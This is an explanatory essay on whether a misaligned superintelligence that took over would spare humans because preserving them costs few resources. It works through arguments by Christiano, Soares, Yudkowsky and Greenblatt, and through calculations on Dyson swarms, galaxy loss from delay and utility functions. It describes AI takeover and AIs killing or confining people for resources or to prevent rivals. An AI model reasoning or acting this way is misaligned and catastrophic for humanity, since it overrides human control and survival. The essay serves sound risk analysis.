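# Would a powerful AI preserve humanity because doing so is cheap?

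## What is the argument that an AI would spare humanity because it is cheap?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans, individually or collectively, at nearly every task. Many researchers expect that someone will build one, and some expect that it could then overpower humanity. They disagree about what would happen to people afterwards. One common view is that people would survive because keeping them alive would take so few of the AI's resources. Humans use hardly any of the Solar System, so an AI that had the rest could leave them the part they use.

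The dispute concerns misaligned AI, meaning an AI whose goals differ from what its developers intended. An AI with the intended goals would presumably protect people even if doing so took a lot of resources. An AI takeover occurs when misaligned AIs gain effectively all power over what happens on Earth and beyond. Humanity could survive a takeover, and someone who thinks survival is likely can still consider takeover a disaster. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a philosophical paper, gives humanity's loss of control over its own future as a reason to call takeover a catastrophe, and that loss would occur even if everyone survived.

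### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. A superintelligence that takes over will command vast resources: the planets, the Sun's output and, in time, other stars.
2. Keeping humans alive would cost it a tiny fraction of those resources.
3. An agent will pay a tiny cost for a small reason.
4. The superintelligence will have at least a small reason to keep humans alive.
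5. So humans will probably survive.

Claims 1 and 2, about resources and cost, are matters of physics and engineering, and people who reject the conclusion mostly accept their broad outline. Most of the disagreement is about claims 3 and 4, which concern motive.

Even if all four premises hold, they address only one way people might die. Ryan Greenblatt distinguishes three in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025). AIs might kill people to gain or keep power. They might want people dead, or want to change them so drastically that it amounts to killing them. Or people might die as a by-product of industrial expansion, as AIs that have gained power rapidly build factories, use more energy and colonise space. The argument that preserving humanity takes few resources applies mainly to this third case. An AI fighting for control has much more at stake than a small fraction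 of its eventual wealth, so a weak desire to spare people may not restrain it.

### The version that needs no care

Some people drop the premise that the AI has a reason to preserve humanity. They argue that even an AI that doesn't care about humans at all will go elsewhere, because space is large and Earth is small.

Pieces of this idea date from the early 1990s. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, argued that biological humans are badly equipped for space and that machines would own it. In Platt's *Superhumanism* (1995), an interview for Wired, Moravec explained that robot industry would move off the planet because robots need no air, weightlessness does not disorient them, and the asteroid belt has minerals and no regulators. But he thought these robots could still threaten Earth. The passage in Elon University's database of predictions describes a "big problem"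 for the humans back home, in which a company goes bankrupt and its unsupervised robots evolve into "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" that turn all the local materials into machines and use all the available solar energy.

Later writers were more optimistic. In *AI's Will Save Us All*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2015) saw no reason for violence between humans and AIs, because humans live in a thin shell of oxygen around one planet and AIs would have a universe to expand into. "AI's will leave the Earth, and never look back," he wrote, comparing Earth to the East African Rift Valley, which most of humanity's ancestors left. The comparison supports his argument poorly, since people who spread across the world did not stop using the Rift Valley.

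Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of deep learning, made a similar point about resources in a 2017 speech. According to TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017), he said AIs would notice that most resources are in space and that Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He added that the rest of the light would not keep escaping. But if AIs capture it, they might also take the light that now reaches Earth.

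People still make this argument. Ugo Bardi, in *The Limits to AIs*, argues in ecological terms that AIs and humans compete for land now, but that AIs will find better energy in space and a boundary like a treeline will then separate the two. Oliver Kornetzke (2026), in *Morning Musings on AI Superintelligence*, grants that an AI might come to see humans as a threat, but argues that it could negotiate, deter them or isolate itself instead of exterminating them, and that it could leave if Earth were the problem.

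The argument depends on the AI having vast resources and giving up very little of them to spare humanity. It also assumes that an agent leaves alone whatever it can do without, a premise its defenders seldom state. An AI with plenty of resources elsewhere may not need Earth, but that alone doesn't give it a reason to refrain from using Earth.

### Why a wholly indifferent AI would still be dangerous

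The worry about indifference rests on two ideas. The first, which philosophers call the orthogonality thesis, is that an agent at nearly any level of intelligence could have nearly any final goal. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, an online essay, gives the stock example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible and might destroy humanity to make slightly more of them. It also reports an objection from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who accepts that such a mind could exist but thinks the practical question is which values are likely in systems trained on human-made material. His objection does not refute the thesis, but it matters for the premise that a superintelligence will have some small reason to keep people, because training on human writing might supply one.

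The other idea, usually called instrumental convergence, is that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so agents with very different goals will tend to seek energy, matter and safety from interference. Even a modest goal can have this effect. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner considers an AI whose only objective is to solve one mathematical conjecture. Letting humans use resources for other purposes would lower its probability of success, if only slightly. Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. A misaligned AI could pose a threat without being conscious, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls the opposite view a common misconception.

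Nate Soares, president of the AI-risk non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), applied these ideas to the no-care version in his 2023 post *But why would the AI kill us?* He asked what an AI would do if it were truly indifferent to humans and other sentient life, and left the question of whether it would be indifferent for another occasion.

Soares begins with the energy stored in living things, which an AI can burn. He recalled, warning that he had not checked the figure in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of collecting a day's sunlight on the same area. The gain would not last, because the biosphere can be burned only once and sunlight keeps arriving. But Soares had an early gain in mind, because cosmic expansion is steadily carrying galaxies out of reach, and an AI that launches its probes sooner can reach a few more of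 them.

Soares argues that an AI could take the biosphere's energy as well as the Sun's, even though the Sun holds vastly more. For an indifferent agent, all that matters is whether the biosphere holds more energy than it takes to extract. Harvesting the Sun would also be lethal even if the AI left people's bodies alone, because Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun in collectors or took it apart.

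Soares adds that an AI might kill people to prevent competition as well as to get fuel. Humans who had just built one superintelligence might build another, and the second could be a real rival to the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than monitoring all of them forever while they try to evade it.

Humans also keep some animals alive. Soares says cows survive partly because nobody can yet rearrange a cow's matter into something more useful. Horses are a more telling case. Their numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived, and those that remain survive because some people like having them around. Soares accepts that an AI would not kill humans if it enjoyed having them around more than it enjoyed anything it could make from their parts, but such an AI would not be indifferent to them.

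His critics argued that an AI would gain little by killing people. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied beneath *But why would the AI kill us?* that the energy in the biosphere was negligible, and that pollution from rapid industrialisation was a likelier danger to people than a shell around the Sun. Carl Shulman, who also writes on AI risk, argued that a powerful AI society could assign several superintelligent guards to every human without noticeably depleting its resources. Both may well be right, but an agent that gives human life no weight at all has no reason to forgo even a small gain. Greenblatt, who thinks human extinction unlikely, agrees. He concludes in his Redwood Research notes that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power, did not care about humans and had no outside incentive to keep them alive.

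The underlying disagreement is about what would happen to people if the AI made no special effort either way. Tipler and Kornetzke picture an AI that leaves Earth, so people would survive unless it had a motive to kill them. Soares pictures one that expands outward from Earth, which would kill people unless it had a reason to spare them. Soares's picture fits the circumstances better, because the AI would start out on this planet, with its first factories here. *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, an online supplement to a book by Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, points out that the AI could use the oceans as coolant and the ground as material for probes. Leaving them unused would delay it. An AI with no wish to expand would be an exception, but Greenblatt notes that if several AIs shared power, a single ambitious one could start the expansion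 unless the others restrained it.

### The version that needs slight care

Christiano accepted that an AI might kill people out of indifference, but thought other causes of death were more likely. He guessed that an AI would gain only between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans, so even a very weak preference about whether humans live would decide whether it spared them. He estimated that a trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and argued that human societies would pay far more than that to protect the environment, to avoid killing people they mostly do not care about, or to respect gods whose existence they doubt. He saw no good reason to be confident that an AI would have no such preference towards the civilisation that made it.

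Shulman wrote that he agreed "approximately in full". He added that an AI might keep humans for reasons other than affection, such as trade, science, or uncertainty about how other powerful beings would respond if it did not. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) likewise argues that misalignment and a vast gap in strength are not enough for catastrophe. It treats a powerful AI with no long-term stake in humanity's future as the bleakest case.

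This version uses every premise on the list but depends almost entirely on the last two. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* states that even where humanity's survival would take trivial resources, it still requires AIs with some slight attachment to humanity's interests. It compares them to people who come upon a civilisation of intelligent octopuses and would not want it to die out if they could save it safely using almost no resources.

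Christiano noticed that if preserving humanity takes almost no resources, a weak preference that humans not exist would be as decisive as a weak preference that they exist. The argument therefore requires a superintelligence to prefer keeping humans, and in a form they would find acceptable.

### What would count as survival

"Keeping humans alive" can mean at least four things. An AI could preserve a living Earth, with a working climate and biosphere. It could house people in shelters without preserving the planet. It could scan their minds and run them on computers as uploads. Or it could store the scans without running them, perhaps to sell to aliens one day, which Soares considers plausible. According to Greenblatt, a living Earth would take more resources than shelters, and shelters more than uploads. Storing the scans would save the resources needed to run the minds, but the AI would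 still have to scan them.

People disagree about whether the forms of preservation that take fewer resources count as survival. Tipler had no qualms about them. He called AIs and "human downloads" basically the same organism, and expected everyone who wished to outlive the Earth to become one. Greenblatt counts an upload as death only if the person would object to it on reflection. Soares says that the continuations of humanity he finds plausible all involve something he would call death. He also doesn't count an improved facsimile of humanity, built to suit the AI's taste, as humanity's survival. An AI might also fail to preserve humanity without killing anyone, by letting everyone now alive die of old age and allowing no more generations.

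The argument therefore depends on the form in which humanity is preserved. If that form needs fewer resources, the premise that an AI could easily spare them is more plausible, but the outcome is less like what most people hope for when they hear that humanity would survive. For example, a reader could accept that an AI would keep stored scans of people without accepting that it would preserve a living Earth.

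### Who rejects the conclusion

Yudkowsky and Soares are the argument's best-known opponents. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and Soares (2026) still argued this in September 2026, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*. The book's online supplement responds to the point that sparing humanity would take few resources by noting that keeping a pile of forty-one stones in the house would also take very little, yet almost nobody does it. On their view, an AI would support humans only if it cared about that result, or its consequences, more than about anything else it could do with the same energy.

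On the evidence so far, that objection refutes the version in which the AI doesn't care about humans at all. It is much weaker against Christiano, who never claimed that cheapness was a motive. To answer him, opponents also need Soares's claim, at the end of his 2023 post, that getting an AI to care even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable and reflects on its own goals, is almost as hard as fully aligning it. Soares did not defend the claim there. When Christiano and Shulman pressed him in the comments, he said that he was not arguing with high confidence against "a small future on a spare asteroid-turned-computer or an alien zoo".

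## How cheap would it be to keep humanity alive?

Christiano guessed that killing humans would give an AI between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, but he gave no calculation. Most of the calculation needs only school geometry and one result from cosmology. By preserving humanity, an AI would give up the value of the best other use of the same resources. These resources are the energy and matter that people would go on using and the time the AI would lose by working around them. The lost time matters far more to an AI that wants to spread through the universe.

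### Sunlight and food

The Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts in all directions. By the time that light reaches Earth's distance, d, it has spread over a sphere of area 4πd². Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is the planet's radius, so its share of the light is

πR² ÷ 4πd² = R² ÷ 4d².

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky uses 6.4 million metres for Earth's radius and 150 billion metres for its distance from the Sun. With these figures, Earth receives about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, which is one part in 2.2 billion, or 0.000000045%. The online supplement to his book with Soares gives the correct ratio, but its percentage, 0.0000045%, is a hundred times too large.

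Earth receives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, which supports the whole biosphere. A human body uses about 100 watts, so 8 billion people use about 800 billion watts, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. Growing their food takes more energy than they get from eating it, because field crops store, very roughly, only a thousandth of the sunlight that falls on them as edible energy. Feeding everyone would therefore take about 800 trillion watts of sunlight, which is 2 × 10⁻¹² of the Sun's output and half a per cent of the sunlight that Earth receives. Fuel and electricity add little, since humanity's total power use is about 12 trillion watts.

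These calculations assume that the population stays about the same size. If human energy use grew by 1 per cent a year, it would rise from 800 gigawatts to the Sun's entire output in about 3,400 years. An AI that wanted to keep preserving humanity with few resources would eventually have to limit human growth.

### Leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm

An AI that wanted most of the Sun's energy would probably build a Dyson swarm, a mass of solar collectors around the Sun. To keep life on Earth alive, it would have to leave a gap in the swarm. In principle, the gap need only let through the one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, but the engineering is harder than it sounds.

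One difficulty is that collectors closer to the Sun orbit faster than Earth does. The supplement says a gap could follow Earth but would not be easy to set up. A collector at Mercury's distance circles the Sun in 88 days and would pass between Earth and the Sun about every four months. Each time, it would have to turn edge-on or move aside.

The gap would also have to be much wider than Earth, because the Sun appears as a disc rather than a point. At Mercury's distance, a hole that left the whole Sun visible from Earth would have a radius of about 430,000 kilometres and take up roughly one part in 70,000 of the swarm's area. Nearly all the light passing through it would miss Earth, so the AI would lose about 30,000 times as much light as Earth receives unless it put more collectors farther out to catch the rest.

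Heat is a bigger problem, because the energy that the collectors absorb leaves the swarm as infrared radiation after the AI uses it. A swarm inside Earth's orbit that shed its heat evenly would send Earth about as much energy as the Sun does now, but in a form that plants cannot use. The freezing that Soares expected would happen only if the AI sent the heat elsewhere. If the swarm had a gap to let sunlight reach Earth, the planet would receive both the sunlight and the infrared, which is why the supplement warns that the infrared would cook the planet unless the AI aimed it carefully.

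*The photovoltaic Dyson sphere* (Peters, 2025) models a swarm of solar cells around the Sun. According to *Kardashev's Curse?*, Shaikh's news summary of the study, a complete swarm near Earth's orbit would warm the planet by 140 degrees, enough to vaporise the oceans. Peters concluded that life on Earth could persist only if the swarm lay beyond Earth's orbit, and that Earth would still need some system to control its temperature. He also described a partial swarm at 2.13 times Earth's distance from the Sun, which would yield 4 per cent of the Sun's power and warm Earth by less than 3 degrees. It would cover 22 per cent of the sphere at that distance, according to pv magazine. A complete sphere of the same cells would yield about 18 per cent of the Sun's power, so an AI that stopped at the partial swarm would give up more than three-quarters of the power available to it. To reduce that loss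 to one part in 2.2 billion, it would have to aim its waste heat away from Earth or cool the planet.

Real Dyson swarms would waste a lot of light anyway. *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* points out that collectors in random orbits would often shade one another, and that catching all of a star's light may be impossible.

Under that 2023 paper's assumptions, collectors with a combined area equal to a full sphere around the Sun would catch about 63 per cent of its light. A builder that could tolerate losing the rest would lose very little more by leaving a gap for Earth.

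All these losses also come from a single star. The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that a civilisation starting from Earth could at most affect a region containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. An AI that could reach most of them would give up almost nothing by leaving humans the entire Sun. The Sun matters to it mainly because its expansion has to start here, and a slower start means reaching fewer stars.

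### Why a delay costs galaxies

Space is expanding, and the expansion is speeding up. Gravity holds each cluster of galaxies together, but the distances between clusters keep growing. Beyond a certain distance they grow so fast that even light leaving Earth today would never arrive. That distance is now about 16.5 billion light years, measured on a scale that factors out the expansion, and Ord calls everything within it the affectable universe. Its radius shrinks by about one light year every year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the volume shrinks by three times as large a fraction:

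3 × (1 ÷ 16.5 billion) ≈ 1 part in 5.5 billion a year.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion. He puts the number of affectable galaxies at about 20 billion, rounded up from 17.5 billion, so about three become unreachable each year. The loss is proportional to the length of the delay.

| Delay | Fraction of reachable resources lost | Galaxies lost, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 1 in a trillion | 0.02 |
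| 1 month | 1 in 60 billion | 0.25 |
| 1 year | 1 in 5 billion | 3 |
| 5 years | 1 in a billion | 15 |

The galaxy counts assume travel at almost the speed of light. *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a study of how a civilisation could spread between galaxies, calculates that probes launched at 99 per cent of light speed could reach about 4.1 billion galaxies, compared with 760 million at 80 per cent and 116 million at 50 per cent. Ord finds that a given delay loses about the same fraction of the reachable galaxies at any of these speeds. An AI with the slowest of these probes would therefore lose about one galaxy for every 43 years of delay, or about a five-hundredth of a galaxy for a month's delay.

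The calculation relies on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. Ord notes that measurements fit that model but do not settle whether the acceleration will continue. If it stopped, galaxies would no longer slip permanently out of reach, and the AI would lose much less by waiting.

Ord sees little reason for a civilisation to hurry. He estimates that waiting a year is worthwhile if it makes the spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion, or raises the chance of a successful launch by that much. An AI might therefore spend months improving its probes before launch. If it could protect people during that time, some of the delay from protecting them would have happened anyway.

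### How long the delay would be

No one has modelled in detail how much sparing humanity would slow an AI's industrial expansion. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth livable would delay it by "more like a month than a year", and thought that people with MIRI's view of how fast AI will develop should expect a delay of hours or days. Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes put the delay at probably less than a month and very likely less than a year.

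The short estimates make sense if AI industry grows exponentially. If an industry doubles at a steady rate, halving its starting stock delays it by one doubling time. If avoiding damage to people and the biosphere left an AI with an eighth of the machines and materials it could otherwise have started with, it would be three doublings behind, or three months if it doubled every month. Armstrong and Sandberg describe this kind of growth in space. In their model, one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury powers mining, and the mined material is used to build more collectors. The whole planet is dismantled in 31 years, with most of its mass removed in the last four. Their assumptions are cautious, and their plan uses no material from Earth's oceans or crust.

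Armstrong and Sandberg also calculated that if each probe carried a 30-gram self-copying machine, a Dyson swarm would need six hours or less to launch enough probes to reach every accessible galaxy. Leaving Earth its share of the sunlight would lengthen a six-hour launch by about ten microseconds. Even with Peters's partial swarm, which yields about an eighth of the power Armstrong and Sandberg assumed, the launch would take around two days.

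That result depends heavily on the weight of the machines. If they weigh 500 tonnes, the upper limit, the longest version of the launch would take 11,400 years. Leaving Earth its share of the light would still add less than three minutes, but using the partial swarm would add more than 80,000 years, a loss of about one part in 60,000. That would give an AI a strong reason to build a complete swarm and handle the heat some other way, or to launch most of its probes from other stars.

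A powerful AI might also want to take the Sun apart. *on eating the sun*, an online essay, points out that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and an AI would need mass to build computers. Keeping Earth lit would then mean leaving the Sun intact or lighting the planet artificially. Even so, sparing the Sun need not delay the AI for long. If it left the whole Solar System to humans and sent one probe, at half the speed of light, to start its industry at the nearest star system, it would lose about nine years. That delay would reduce the resources it could eventually reach by a little under two parts in a billion.

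These figures make Christiano's range look reasonable. His trillionth corresponds to a delay of about two days and his billionth to five years, so his guess of a month falls between them. Greenblatt's estimate of well under a billionth also fits, since he expects a delay of less than a year. Both men are describing a single patient AI, or a group that acts as one.

### The price of each form of preservation

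Greenblatt roughly estimates that preserving a living Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources, and that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth, or possibly less. Keeping people in shelters would take an amount somewhere in between. An AI that used shelters could boil the oceans and destroy the biosphere, so it would avoid most of the delay of protecting the planet.

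Stored brain scans would take up almost no material. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the connections in a human brain would fill about 100 terabytes, and that a gram of diamond could hold 5 × 10²² bits, using two kinds of carbon atom as ones and zeros. At that density, scans of all 8 billion people would fit in about 130 grams. We don't know whether a record of the connections would be enough to recreate a person. Scanning everyone would presumably take far more resources than storing the results, and an AI in a hurry might not wait until it could scan them.

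| Form | What the AI would have to provide | Rough price |
|---|---|---|
| Living Earth | Earth's matter, 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight, protection from waste heat | Under a billionth |
| Shelters | 800 gigawatts of food energy, or about 800 trillion watts of light to grow it, plus housing | Between the prices of a living Earth and uploads |
| Uploads | Scans of everyone and computers to run them | About a trillionth or less |
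| Stored scans | Scans of everyone and about 130 grams of storage | Less than uploads |

A comment beneath *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes an option that would take even fewer resources. An AI could let everyone die and later restart humanity from genetic data and internet archives, with AIs posing as the first generation of adults. The commenter acknowledges that this would kill everyone now alive. Few people would call it survival, though it would preserve humanity in a sense.

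### When preservation would be expensive

The low estimate assumes that an AI that delays loses only the galaxies that cosmic expansion carries out of reach in the meantime. An AI competing with others can lose far more. Suppose two AIs are equally strong and each doubles its industry every month. If one pauses for a month to protect people, it ends up with half as much industry as its rival. Its share of the total falls from a half to a third, a loss about ten billion times the loss from cosmic expansion. If both double every week instead, a month's pause reduces its share to below 5 per cent.

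Christiano considered conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. He argued that moving a few days faster gains almost nothing for AIs as a group, but can gain one of them a great deal at the others' expense. Greenblatt adds that this danger arises only if the AIs can't coordinate. If they could all agree to spare Earth and enforce the agreement, none would fall behind. Soares replied that he did not expect long fights over resources, because he thought a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, competition is less of a danger to people, and an AI is more likely to give up very little by sparing them.

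Impatience has a similar effect. An AI that valued results 1 per cent less for each year it had to wait would lose about one part in 1,200 of the value of its plans from a month's delay, some 50 million times the cosmological loss. Greenblatt gives an example in which losing one part in a million from a month's delay could outweigh a slight wish to spare people. That corresponds to a discount rate of only about 0.001 per cent a year. But he also argues that impatient AIs are less likely to take over, because they have less to gain from a distant future and more reason to accept a deal with humans now.

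An AI might also place special value on Earth. Christiano's example is an AI that wants to turn this planet in particular into a giant data centre. Such an AI would lose just as much by giving up Earth, however large the universe is.

During a takeover, how much an AI gives up by sparing people depends on whether doing so makes it more likely to lose. If sparing them lowers its chance of success by one percentage point, its expected loss is 1 per cent of everything it hopes to gain. By Ord's figures, that equals the loss from waiting about 50 million years. Christiano thought that relatively weak AIs might kill many people during a takeover, either by carrying out threats or because they had no other reliable way to make humans harmless. But Greenblatt notes that killing fewer people might help an AI keep human allies while it still needs them.

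After a takeover, the remaining danger to the AI is the one Soares raised, that humans build a rival to it. Shulman replied that the AI could easily supply guards for everyone, and that these guards could also run the humans' habitat. The energy available supports his reply, since a trillionth of the Sun's output is 380 trillion watts, or about 47 kilowatts for every person alive, which is 470 times what a human body uses.

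Guards would have to be very reliable, though. If keeping humans alive left even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything to a rival, the expected loss from that risk alone would be as large as the loss from a five-year delay. Christiano thought that even a moderately advanced civilisation could push the chance of serious trouble from humans well below one in a billion, using much less than a trillionth of its resources. That is plausible for an AI that already controls every factory and computer on Earth, but less so for one that has only just won, while people still have the knowledge and hardware that produced it. Stored scans cannot build anything, so an AI worried about rivals would have a reason to store people as data even if it could easily spare the resources to leave them a living Earth.

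## Does a small price mean that it gets paid?

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky compared asking a superintelligence for Earth's sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but he would say no. Earth receives 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light, and $77 is the same fraction of Arnault's fortune, which was about $170 billion at the time.

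Yudkowsky meant the comparison only as an answer to people who expected AIs to leave Earth alone just because the Solar System is large. He did not deny that Arnault does some good with his money. If Arnault bought a $77 cookie, his wanting it would explain the purchase far better than his $170 billion would. Even if he spent all of that money on random $77 purchases, he could make only about 2.2 billion of them, and far more things than that cost $77.

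Yudkowsky asked why the Solar System would need to be large if someone could make an AI care about people, since a tiny part of the sunlight that reaches Earth would keep everyone alive. This is a fair point about an AI that cares a lot, but the Solar System's size could still matter to an AI that cares only slightly, because the AI would have to give up a smaller share of its resources.

### One claimant or billions?

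Readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One of them put his donations at around $100 million, about 0.06 per cent of $170 billion. An earlier version of the essay, posted on Twitter, used Bill Gates as the example and addressed this objection by arguing that Gates gives to charity for his own purposes and still won't give the money to you.

Another reader thought Arnault would refuse because he couldn't say yes to everyone. Giving $77 to each of 8 billion people would take about $617 billion, more than three times his fortune. But a superintelligence would need to preserve only one Earth, and the reader guessed that Arnault would pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Someone else added that humanity would be asking to keep what it already has, and that this is easier to grant than a gift.

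The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replied that this argument singles out humanity from all the causes an AI might support. He imagined people begging GPT-100, a distant successor of today's models, to spare Earth. If it agreed, the GPT-99s would want an Earth too, then the GPT-98s, and so on. GPT-100 might prefer to help some struggling GPT-89s. It might also be more impressed by the early humans who invented fire and language than by those who invented AI. If it wanted humans for research, it could simulate them with far fewer resources.

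Some readers thought humanity had a better claim than that. One pointed out that humans got AI started. Vladimir Nesov argued that humanity already exists, so an AI can't avoid deciding what happens to it. The older AIs in Gwern's story would exist too, but there would have to be an enormous number of them for their requests to take up too much of the AI's resources. If GPT-100 gave a hundred generations of predecessors a billionth of its resources each, it would give away one ten-millionth in total. Gwern's argument works only if there are many millions of claimants or the AI sets aside almost nothing for any of them.

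### When an agent pays

Suppose preserving humanity takes a fraction c of an AI's resources R, and the AI values the result at w. The AI will preserve humanity if w is greater than the value of the best other use of those resources. Yudkowsky and Soares apply this test in *To a powerful AI, wouldn't preserving humans be a negligible expense?*, and it holds for any agent that weighs what it gains against what it gives up. The test is harder to pass the more the agent values additional resources when it already has a lot.

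An agent has linear returns if each further unit of resources is worth as much to it as the last. The AI that wants as many paperclips as possible is an example. If we measure value in galaxies, such an AI has R if it lets humanity die and (1 − c)R + w if it preserves humanity. It therefore pays only if

w > cR.

The upper end of the estimates of c for a living Earth is 10⁻⁹. Probes travelling at 99 per cent of light speed could reach roughly 4 billion galaxies, so if R is that number, cR is about 4 galaxies. At a hundred billion stars per galaxy, the AI would have to value humanity more than 400 billion stars, or 50 stars for every person alive.

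Growing richer doesn't make an AI more likely to preserve humanity. The delay involved loses the AI a roughly fixed fraction of the galaxies it could reach, so the more it could reach, the more it loses. Consider an AI that would give up at most one galaxy to preserve humanity. If its probes could travel at only half the speed of light, it could reach 116 million galaxies and would lose about 0.12 of a galaxy by preserving humanity, so it would do so. If it then invented probes that travelled at 99 per cent of light speed, it would lose 4 galaxies by preserving humanity, so it would let humanity die.

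An agent has diminishing returns if each further unit is worth less to it than the last. With logarithmic returns, a common example, every doubling of resources adds the same value, so going from one galaxy to two is worth as much as going from 2 billion to 4 billion. The AI now compares ln R with ln((1 − c)R) + w, where ln is the natural logarithm. R cancels out, and the AI pays if

w > −ln(1 − c) ≈ c.

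If c = 10⁻⁹, the AI would preserve humanity as long as w exceeds 10⁻⁹. Doubling the AI's resources is worth about 0.69 on the same scale, so the AI would only have to value preserving humanity more than about one 690-millionth as much as doubling its resources. This threshold is the same whether the AI has 4 galaxies or 4 billion.

If returns diminish more slowly than under logarithmic utility, a richer AI still needs to care more about humanity before it will preserve it, but if they diminish faster, it can care less. The table shows the smallest w at which an AI would preserve humanity, again with c = 10⁻⁹. In every row, one unit of w is the value of a galaxy, calculated from the marginal value of resources to an AI that has exactly one galaxy.

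| Value of r galaxies to the AI | w needed with 4 million galaxies | w needed with 4 billion galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| r (linear) | 0.004 | 4 |
| 2√r (slowly diminishing) | 0.000002 | 0.00006 |
| ln r (logarithmic) | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1 − 1/r (levels off) | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

An AI might well have several goals, with different returns on each. Yudkowsky thinks that training could produce an AI with a hundred assorted goals, and that it could probably always advance at least one of them by using a little more energy. If the AI adds up how well it does on each goal, that goal will eventually matter most. Suppose it values r galaxies at ln r + r/1,000. The logarithmic part accounts for nearly all the value of getting more when the AI has one galaxy, but the linear part does when it has 4 billion. The w needed to save humanity is then 0.004, about 4 million times what the logarithmic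 part alone would require.

Yudkowsky also doubts that an AI content with modest resources would stay that way. It might build a more ambitious successor to do its work, or rewrite itself to be more ambitious, because that could achieve its goals with the least effort.

### Peaches and apples

A commenter on Greenblatt's Redwood Research notes raised the same question in reply to his argument that a very weak motive could be enough to save people from industrial expansion. The commenter thought it was a fallacy to go from "slight caring" to a slight percentage of resources. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents just eats peaches, rather than filling 1 per cent of the pantry with apples. A taste for variety might change that, but a person satisfied with five kinds of fruit would still never buy their tenth favourite.

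The commenter supposed that preserving Earth meant giving up one galaxy, a billionth of the total. An AI that slightly preferred humans to live might still prefer having the galaxy by far. On this view, slight care for humans affects what the AI does only if it also has something like diminishing returns on everything else it wants.

Greenblatt replied that he was not assuming diminishing returns or a taste for variety. By slight caring he meant willingness to spend between a trillionth and a billionth of one's resources on something, even after learning that one is extremely rich. This is fixed-share care, because the fraction stays the same however rich one becomes. He called the attitude to apples a "slight preference" and agreed that it could be outweighed by the galaxies. An AI with such a preference has fixed-value care, meaning that it would give up a set amount of other value for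 humanity, whatever fraction of its resources that is.

An AI with logarithmic returns and a constant w behaves as if it had fixed-share care. But an AI with linear returns on galaxies could still refuse to kill existing people to get more galaxies. Greenblatt argued that humans often have motives like this. He thought even fairly utilitarian people, who judge actions by the total good they produce, probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain a galaxy, or kill aliens for their resources if leaving them alone meant giving up so little. He accepted that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't have this scruple, because it wouldn't care that humans were using the matter first.

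His reply answers the fallacy charge, but only by assuming that the AI has a stronger kind of care. An AI with fixed-share care of a billionth will, by definition, spend a billionth of its resources on keeping people alive. But it is uncertain whether an AI would have that kind of care, which is much less likely than a mere preference, all else being equal, that people live. In a later comment, Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 35 per cent that AIs would intrinsically care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive.

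Christiano's evidence from human spending, in the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, doesn't settle which kind of care people have. Societies would readily spend a trillionth of their resources on a minor cause, but that is only about $100 a year, while a trillionth of 4 billion galaxies is 400 million stars. Someone with fixed-value care would gladly pay $100 to preserve a harmless civilisation but might refuse to give up 400 million stars for it, and no human has ever been rich enough to face that second choice.

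### Which kind of care would an advanced AI have?

The commenter who mentioned peaches thought fixed-share care made sense for humans and for "parliaments of subagents", but not for typical agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for good results. A parliament here is a mind whose parts have different goals and bargain over what to do. If each part controls a share of the budget, a part with a billionth of the influence can spend a billionth of the resources on humans, even if another part would get more value from those resources. If the AI instead adds its goals together and maximises the total, nearly all the resources go to the goal with linear returns. Nobody knows which kind of mind a superintelligence would resemble more.

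Another commenter criticized fixed-share care as a form of scope insensitivity, the human tendency to value saving 200,000 birds hardly more than saving 2,000. The commenter argued that building this tendency into a superintelligence would badly damage its general abilities. Greenblatt replied that an advanced AI might well have preferences that are not entirely linear, or that concern more than how matter ends up, though these preferences could be very inhuman.

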